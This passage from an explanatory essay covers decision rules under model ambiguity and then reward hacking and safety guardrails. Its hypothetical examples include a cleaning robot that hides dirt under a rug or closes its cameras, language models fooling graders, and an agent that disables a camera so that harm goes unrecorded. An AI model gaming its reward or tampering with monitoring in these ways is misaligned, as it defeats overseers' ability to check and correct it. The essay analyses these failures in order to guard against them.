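The theorem doesn't show that a set built from data contains the true model, or how large the set should be. But the basic guarantee of worst-case planning doesn't depend on the axioms. Someone who rejects all six as a theory of rationality can still rely on the worst case as a lower bound on a plan's value if the true model is in the set.

### One red ball

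Suppose someone removes 29 of the red balls, leaving one. A bet on red then has an expected value of $1.48. A bet on black would be worth about $44 if the other 60 balls were evenly split, but its worst-case value is still $0. The max-min bettor therefore chooses red because there might be no black balls, though nothing suggests that this is likely.

Ellsberg didn't defend the pure rule, and objected that it ignores whatever evidence there is about probabilities. He proposed scoring each option by

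ρ × (expected value under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value),

where ρ is the agent's confidence in the estimate. With ρ at 1/4 and an even split as the estimate, the bettor makes the common choices in the original urn but switches to black once fewer than eight red balls remain. This is the same as max-min over a smaller set, with every distribution moved a quarter of the way toward the estimate. The score is then a reliable floor only if the truth lies in the smaller set.

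Data can shrink the set instead. If ten draws with replacement from the 60 balls give five black and five yellow, a 95% confidence interval for the share of black runs from about 19% to 81%. The worst-case expected payoff from betting on black rises to about $17, and max-min no longer favors betting on the single red ball. For engineers, this objection is a reason to base the set's boundary on evidence.

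A Bayesian can also object that the best estimate already accounts for the worst possibilities, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. Ellsberg's imagined bettor replies that a poorly founded estimate is good enough for penny bets but not for large ones. A planner can reply more convincingly that the optimizer's curse inflates the winning plan's score, which justifies some correction. However, Bayesian shrinkage would also provide one.

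### Information that makes beliefs vaguer

In standard Bayesian theory, free information is worth having before a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that this can fail for sets of probabilities. In dilation, which they had analyzed in a 1993 paper, the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the agent learns.

Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin whose chance of heads, θ, could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The friend reveals only whether the two coins match. The probability of a match is

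½θ + ½(1 − θ) = ½,

and the probability that both are heads is ½θ. After hearing "match", the probability that the fair coin shows heads is therefore θ. After hearing "no match", it is 1 − θ. Before the report it was exactly 50%, and after either report it lies anywhere between 10% and 90%.

The agent now chooses between $4 for certain and a bet that pays $10 if the fair coin lands heads. Without the report, the bet has an expected value of $5, so a max-min agent takes it. After either report, its worst-case expected value is $1, so the agent takes the $4. An agent that foresees this would pay up to $1 not to hear the report.

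The wide range fairly describes what the agent knows. A match would be strong evidence for heads if θ were 0.9 and for tails if θ were 0.1, and the agent can't tell which is the case. But it is hard to defend giving up a $5 bet when the agent would do so after either possible report.

The second coin could stand for an uncalibrated sensor on a robot. A planner that recomputes its worst case after every reading may do worse with the sensor than without it. Scoring complete policies in advance avoids this, because they include ignoring the sensor and taking the bet, which still has a worst-case value of $5.

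### Plans that the planner later rejects

The courier who planned to search building B, and then switched to A after a phone call, had a related problem. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that such reversals lead to choices no rational agent should accept. One of their examples, rescaled to Ellsberg's urn, has two offers:

- **Offer 1** is free and pays $90 on red or yellow.
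- **Offer 2** costs $1 and pays $90 on yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the bettor hears this and then chooses to bet the $90 on red or on black.

A max-min bettor takes Offer 2 and plans to choose black, because "black or yellow" has a floor of $60, or $59 after the fee. The bettor then learns that the ball isn't yellow. As with the courier's parcel, updating each possible mix by Bayes' rule gives red the better floor, so the bettor switches to red. The bettor has now paid $1 for a bet on red or yellow, which Offer 1 provided for free.

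A bettor who foresees the switch takes Offer 1 and avoids wasting the dollar, but settles for a floor of $30. If Offer 2 had no fee, this bettor would pay up to $30 to choose between red and black without hearing whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to a statistician who would rather not look at the data.

A robot that replans at every step can lose the floor it computed at the start, because that floor applies only to the original plan. If the robot later switches to a plan with a better floor at that moment, its floor as seen from the start can drop, in this example from $59 to $29.

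### What consistency costs

Epstein and Schneider show that an agent satisfying the max-min axioms at every stage never reverses its plans if and only if its set of distributions is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. In the urn example, a rectangular set must include every combination of an allowed probability of yellow and an allowed split between red and black once yellow is ruled out. Most robust planning algorithms make a similar assumption to keep the computation manageable.

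The original set isn't rectangular. Yellow can have a probability from 0 to 2/3, and red can have from 1/3 to all of the remaining probability. Combining these freely adds distributions that match urns with as few as 10 or as many as 90 red balls, although the urn is known to contain 30. The lowest expected value is then $0 for "black or yellow" and $30 for "red or yellow". The bettor plans on red from the beginning and never switches, but gives up "black or yellow", which has a guaranteed expected value of $60. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that consistency reverses Ellsberg's choice in their example. Making the coin example rectangular is just as awkward, since it allows the fair coin a 10% chance of heads.

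They find consistency more natural when uncertainty arrives one step at a time, as in a random walk whose chance of moving up lies in some range at every step. An MDP whose transitions are estimated separately is similar. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rationality shouldn't work only for convenient sequences of information. This objection matters less for a machine whose designers know what its sensors will report and when, although adding a sensor may require a new set of models.

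A planner can also commit to a complete policy in advance. In Offer 2, it bets on black after the announcement and keeps the floor of $59. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that such a planner responds to sunk costs. Suppose the bettor can choose whether to buy the prize on yellow beforehand. At a price of $29, the bettor buys it and later bets on black, for a floor of $31. At $31, the bettor doesn't buy it and bets on red, for a floor of $30. After the bettor hears that the ball isn't yellow, the urn and the prizes are the same in both cases, but the bettor chooses differently.

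That is a serious problem if the choice is supposed to express a belief about the ball, but much less serious for an engineer, because the worst-case guarantee applies to the whole policy and a program can store a policy. Computing a response to every possible observation in advance is harder. Infra-Bayesian updating addresses this by keeping track of the branches that didn't happen. Another method, from Hanany and Klibanoff, discards the models that would cause a reversal, which here are the mixes with fewer than 15 black balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that nothing the bettor heard was evidence against those mixes.

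*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* (2009), a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, argues that many of their criticisms don't apply to newer models of ambiguity, and that sensible people facing real decisions may find caution about unknown odds appealing. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people in Ellsberg's experiment misapply a rule of thumb that serves them well when an opponent can manipulate the odds. If so, their explanation partly supports cautious planners, because model exploitation does tilt the odds against a planner, even though nobody rigs Ellsberg's urn after the bettor chooses a color.

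### Two bets that guarantee a profit

The philosopher Adam Elga brought a related argument against imprecise probabilities of any kind. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers two bets on the same claim, offered one right after the other:

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 |

An agent with a single probability p for the claim expects to gain from bet A if p is below 60% and from bet B if p is above 40%, so it always accepts at least one. If the agent's probabilities instead range from 20% to 80%, each bet has a worst-case expected value of −$5. A max-min agent that judges each bet separately refuses both and passes up the sure $5 it would get by accepting both.

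An agent that plans ahead accepts both bets, since together they pay at least $5. Elga replies that if the agent cares only about money, having taken A shouldn't change whether B is worth taking. Under max-min it does, because B removes the risk that A created. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) gives a rule that solves Elga's puzzle, then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to solve.

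An engineer can make the mistake Elga describes by setting a margin for each component separately. Two backup systems may each look unacceptable in the worst case even though one works exactly when the other fails, so the engineer has to evaluate the worst case for the whole system.

### Rival rules on one table

Other decision rules also account for uncertainty about the model. The table below adds a third action to the two used to introduce the max-min rule and gives each action's value under three models.

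| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| Action B | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Action C | 7 | 7 | 0 |

An action's regret under a model is how far it falls short of the best action available under that model. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Action C's regret is never more than 3 points.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth ambiguity rule (2005) gives each model a weight wᵢ. It applies a concave function φ to the action's value vᵢ under each model and averages the results, so a bad model counts for more than its weight but doesn't decide everything. If φ(v) = −exp(−v/λ), the average is equivalent to a sure value of

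−λ log Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−vᵢ/λ).

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control, an engineering method, into economics. In the penalized form of their rule, Nature may choose any distribution but incurs a penalty of λ per unit of KL divergence from a reference distribution. If Nature reweights the models in this table, the result is exactly the formula above, so the two rules share a row. All the weights are 1/3.

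| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 3.67 | 4.67 | A |
| Max-min | −5 | 3 | 0 | B |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 8 | 6 | 3 | C |
| Smooth or penalized, λ = 10 | 2.30 | 3.66 | 4.09 | C |
| Smooth or penalized, λ = 5 | 0.02 | 3.64 | 3.49 | B |

If the weight of Model 3 falls to one in a million, expected value and both versions of the smooth or penalized rule choose A. Max-min still chooses B, and minimax regret still chooses C.

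The smooth and penalized rules give different scores when ordinary chance is involved. Suppose a bet wins or loses 10 points on the flip of a coin known to be fair. The smooth rule averages within each model first, so it scores the bet at 0. Hansen and Sargent's penalty normally applies to changes in the outcome probabilities of one reference model, so the worst case can include a biased coin. With λ at 10, the bet scores −4.3.

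Minimax regret can change its choice when an option is added, even if it would not choose that option. For example, none of the rules would choose an Action D worth −10, −10 and 11 under Models 1, 2 and 3, but adding it raises the regret of the other actions under Model 3, and minimax regret switches from C to B. This weakness matters for planners because their search keeps adding options. If Model 3 overrates D, that error changes the decision even though the planner never carries out D.

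The alternatives can also lead an agent to reverse its plans. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that the smooth rule can avoid reversals only under a condition similar to rectangularity. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that, under a standard monotonicity assumption, evaluating a plan backward one step at a time requires constant absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that adding the same sure amount of utility to every option can't change the agent's caution. The exponential φ used here has this property, but many others don't. According to Epstein and Schneider, the version of Hansen and Sargent's rule with a fixed limit on divergence allows reversals in general but keeps the agent to the plan it originally chose, which may be enough for a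 robot.

Only the max-min score is the least an action can earn under any model in the set. Action C scores 4.09 under the smooth rule but earns 0 if Model 3 is true. An engineer who wants a guaranteed minimum but also wants to account for probabilities can set a requirement for the worst case and use another rule to choose among the actions that meet it. If no action may earn less than 0 under any model, A is excluded, and C has a higher average than B (4.67 compared with 3.67).

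## Errors in the world model and gaps in the safety specification

The decision rules compared so far all assume that outcomes are scored correctly. But a planner that predicts an action's effects exactly can still choose a harmful action if its reward or safety specification rates the result as acceptable. Taking the worst case over transition models does not fix this gap in the specification, and can make the planner more likely to exploit it.

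### A robot that hides the dirt

Suppose a cleaning robot's score depends on how much dirt its camera detects. The robot can try to clean a stain or cover it with a rug, but it loses a few points for untidiness if it uses the rug. One of its two world models predicts that the stain will wash out, and the other predicts that it won't.

| | Model 1: stain washes out | Model 2: stain only fades | Average | Worst case |
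|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the stain | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Cover the stain | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A planner that averages over the models picks cleaning when Model 1's probability is above 25%. The max-min planner picks covering. It correctly predicts that the rug will hide the stain, but the owner wanted a clean floor and would score covering at 0.

Write V(π, P, R) for the value of policy π under transition model P and reward R, and P* and R* for the true ones. The amount by which the planner overrates a policy is

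V(π, P, R) − V(π, P*, R*) = [V(π, P, R) − V(π, P*, R)] + [V(π, P*, R) − V(π, P*, R*)].

The first bracket is the model error, which is 0 for covering. The second is the specification gap, which is 7. An ambiguity set of transition models varies only P, and P doesn't appear in the second bracket, so no choice of set can shrink the gap for a given policy. The basic guarantee still holds, since the robot earns the promised 7 points.

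Max-min favors covering because its score is the same under both models. Tampering with a measurement is often more predictable than doing the work. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, cite an older example of a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its cameras. With the cameras closed, the score doesn't depend on what the models predict about stains.

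Caution can also help by accident. If the robot has never moved a rug, a third model might predict that the rug will slip and expose the stain, for a score of 2, and the max-min planner would clean. But once data about rugs rule out that model, the planner goes back to covering the stain, so a more accurate world model leads to a worse result.

### Rewriting model exploitation as reward hacking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as exploitable transition models do. It proves that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking with the transitions held fixed.

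Suppose the true model ranks policy π above π′, and the planner's model ranks them the other way. Under the true model, let F(π) list how often π takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted as usual. A policy's value is the sum of these visit counts multiplied by the rewards. Now define a new reward,

R′ = F(π′) − F(π).

Under R′, the value of π′ minus the value of π is the sum of the squares of the entries of F(π′) − F(π). This is positive, because two policies with different values can't have identical visit counts. So with the true transitions, π has the higher value under the original reward and π′ has the higher value under R′.

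For the courier whose north road is open 40% of the time, let π be "always south" and π′ be "always north". With γ = 0.9, R′ is 5.26 for choosing north at the depot and −5.26 for choosing south. It is 0.95 for running into a barrier and −0.95 for a delivery. "Always north" therefore has a value of 28.6, and "always south" has a value of −28.6. No firm would write such a reward, and the proof only guarantees that it reverses the ranking of these two policies. So the theorem doesn't imply that a fix for reward hacking would also fix a faulty world model.

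The reverse construction isn't always possible. Suppose the firm means to give the courier 1 point per step for choosing south, but the contract gives the point for choosing north, wherever either choice leads. If the only policies are "always north" and "always south", the policies score 10 and 0 under the contract, and 0 and 10 under the firm's real preferences, so the two rewards are hackable. But no transition model can reverse the contract's ranking, because the points don't depend on where the courier ends up. A worst-case planner would therefore compute the same two scores however many transition models were in its set.

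### Taking the worst case over rewards

An obvious response is to put several reward functions in the set. Grand-Clément shows that if the transitions are known, the worst case over rewards is much easier to compute than the worst case over transitions, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. For a finite list of reward functions, the planner can find the max-min policy without assuming rectangularity by solving a linear program, which standard algorithms do quickly.

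The best policy may have to choose at random, as with the courier's two roads. The courier could do better by learning from the first trip which road was open. A robot with a faulty specification can't learn what was intended in this way, because it observes only the score that the specification assigns. For example, the camera's reading of a covered stain is the same whatever the owner meant.

Adding one more reading of the instructions is enough to make the cleaning robot clean the floor instead of covering the dirt. If the set also includes "no dirt on the floor, visible or not", the worst case for covering falls from 7 to 0, while the worst case for cleaning stays at 6. The realizability problem returns here for rewards, since someone has to think of the reading that the owner intended. Overcaution also returns, because adding a reading in which wetting the floor counts as damage could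 rule out cleaning as well.

Liu, Sun and Zheng avoid listing the readings. They start with a proxy reward, which is the imperfect one that the designers wrote, and a trusted reference policy. Their set contains every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy over the situations the reference policy visits. If the true reward is in that set and the new policy never goes anywhere the reference policy doesn't, its true improvement over the reference policy is at least

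r × A − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − A²),

in standard deviations of the true reward. Here A is the policy's average gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations of the proxy, and χ² measures how far its visits depart from those of the reference policy. With A = 2 and χ² = 8, the guaranteed improvement is 0.93 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.4, the bound is −1.03, so the policy could be worse than the reference. In effect, this defense against a faulty reward tells the planner to stay close to trusted behavior, much like the methods that keep a planner near its training data.

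The researchers tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and a language model. Its worst-case returns were better than those of ORPO, an earlier method that also penalizes departures from a reference policy, and its true returns were roughly comparable. The worst-case result is less impressive because the method optimizes worst-case return directly. The researchers also left out of these figures any runs that reached situations the reference policy never visits, where the set allows arbitrarily bad rewards. They chose r in each environment by searching for the value that gave the best worst-case return, so the chosen value is not evidence of how well the proxy tracks the true reward.

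A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when this assumption held, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from the proxy. In the pandemic task, for example, the proxy counted infections and the strictness of restrictions but left out political cost. The general version, which doesn't assume a list of features, did only slightly worse when features were missing.

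### Panels of reward models

Language models provide a test case in which the transitions can't be wrong, because the next state is the text so far plus the word the model adds, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. The reward is still uncertain. It usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A language model trained against it can learn to write answers that score well without being better.

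Developers can train several reward models and combine their scores. Hahami and colleagues show that common ways of combining them are limits or approximations of Hansen and Sargent's penalized rule, applied to reward scores. A very large penalty β gives the average, and a β near zero gives the minimum. Suppose eight reward models score an answer at 8 and two score it at 2. The average is 6.8, the minimum is 2, and the penalized rule with β = 2 gives 4.9. A popular shortcut subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With β = 0.5 it gives 0.4, lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues also note earlier findings that the minimum can do worse than the average when the reward models are few or make similar errors.

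A panel helps more when its members make independent mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on the average of n independent approximations of the true reward approaches the result of training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. Using a hundred times as many reward models would therefore cut the gap about tenfold. But reward models that learn from similar data share many errors, as do the world models in an ensemble.

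Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give an answer 7, the answer may deserve 7, or it may deserve 0 and all five may have made the same mistake. Searching for high-scoring answers makes the problem worse. Suppose ten judges have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between any two judges. Averaging their scores reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent judges would. If a system then picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, the judges' average score overestimates that answer by at most 2.8 points on average, compared with at most 1.2 for ten independent judges. Even infinitely many judges with the same correlation would lower the bound only to 2.6.

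Detecting an error that all the judges share requires an outside measure of quality, such as a person's direct inspection. But random noise in a single outside measure looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two outside measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model was trained on school mathematics problems, with several models grading its solutions. Accuracy rose at first but later fell while the combined grade kept rising, as had happened with a single grader. Using several graders made training smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Taking the lowest grade wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because even the lowest grade is high when a solution fools every grader.

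### Real harm and recorded harm

Bengio and colleagues include uncertainty about the specification in their guardrail's posterior. The designers can describe harm in ordinary language, and each theory then combines a model of the world with one reading of the word "harm", so the guardrail never has to choose a single reading. However, ordinary experience may never show which reading is right. If two readings agree about every recorded case, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged, and the guardrail stays just as cautious after ten years of data. People can resolve the ambiguity by labeling cases on which the readings differ.

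The two readings that are hardest to separate are "harm occurred" and "the system recorded that harm occurred". As long as the record is accurate, both predict the same observations, so their odds stay fixed. Suppose someone then gets hurt while the camera is broken, and the record shows no harm. If that record had a 1% chance under the first reading and a 99% chance under the second, the odds move by a factor of 99 toward the second, which is the wrong one.

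The proof that the true theory keeps its weight doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the theory that generates the data, and the guardrail's data come from the record. An agent could exploit this by looking for situations where the record misses the harm it does.

Bengio and colleagues suggest preventing the first case of tampering. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to remain in the plausible set until the record first fails. Suppose an agent proposes to disable a camera. Under the real-harm theory, which has a posterior of 2%, tampering counts as a harm and the chance of harm is 90%. Under the recorded-harm theory, the chance is 1%. The average is 2.8%, so an averaging guardrail with a 10% threshold allows the action. A guardrail that takes the maximum over the plausible set blocks it, so in this case the worst case does protect against a faulty reading of the specification.

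The real-harm theory has to count the tampering itself as harm, because disabling a camera may hurt nobody at the time. Once the camera is off, no accidents are recorded. If the real-harm theory predicts a recorded accident on 1% of days, 1,000 days without one reduce its odds by a factor of about 23,000, and it may drop out of the plausible set. A camera that breaks on its own has the same effect, so people need to check the recording equipment even if the agent is cautious.

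### Outcomes the model has no variable for

When a plan goes wrong, engineers can often find the cause by comparing the model's prediction with what happened. The model was wrong if the two differ, and the specification was wrong if they match but people object to the result.

Some failures fit neither description. Suppose the cleaning robot uses a solvent that gives off toxic fumes, and its world model has variables for dirt, furniture and battery charge but none for air quality. The robot predicts a clean floor and gets one, so every variable in the model has the right value. The result also satisfies the specification, which can't rule out the fumes because it can only refer to variables in the model. Adding air quality to the model wouldn't change the robot's choice unless someone also wrote a rule about it.

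Even the hidden stain could reflect a fault in the model or in the specification, depending on what the model represents. If the model represents the room only as a camera image, a covered stain and a clean floor can be nearly the same state, and no rule about images will reliably distinguish them. If the model tracks what is under the rug, hiding the stain is purely a fault in the specification.

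The guaranteed safe AI proposal requires a world model to cover every effect relevant to the safety specification. The specification determines what is relevant, so if it omits air quality, a model that omits air quality meets the requirement. A verifier could then prove that a robot is safe under the specification even if it pollutes the air. Adding transition models with the same variables wouldn't expose the problem.

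### Which problem is harder

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specification is difficult. Their first argument for why AI may be dangerous is that a formal goal tends to differ substantially from what people meant. They point to existing formal theories of harm and causation, and to definitions that work within one setting. They also suggest using several specifications, or a learned distribution over them, and want society to decide through collective deliberation how much risk to accept.

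Defenders of the approach add that many useful specifications are narrow. Proving that a program never sends data over an unauthorized channel doesn't require a theory of human welfare or a model of the whole economy. They argue that once a world model contains the right variables and someone has defined harm in terms of them, checking an action may be fairly easy.

Critics reply that getting those variables is most of the problem. A large neural network may predict the world very well even though no one can tell which of its internal numbers mean that a person is hurt. Researchers call extracting this information eliciting latent knowledge, and it falls between modeling and specification. Some critics expect ordinary prediction errors to matter less as AI systems improve, and worry more about systems that represent a danger internally but don't report it. An ensemble wouldn't help if all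 its members had that fault. These critics also doubt that a narrow specification makes the modeling much easier, because almost anything in the world can affect whether someone gets hurt.

The defenders are more convincing about software permissions, where engineers can list the relevant variables and state the rule exactly, but the critics are more convincing about a rule such as "never cause serious harm to a person", which needs both a broad model and a reliable way to recognize harm in it. Bengio and colleagues intend their guardrail for broad rules like this one. It doesn't require developers to write a formal constraint, but it needs a process that generates trustworthy data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave building that process to future work.
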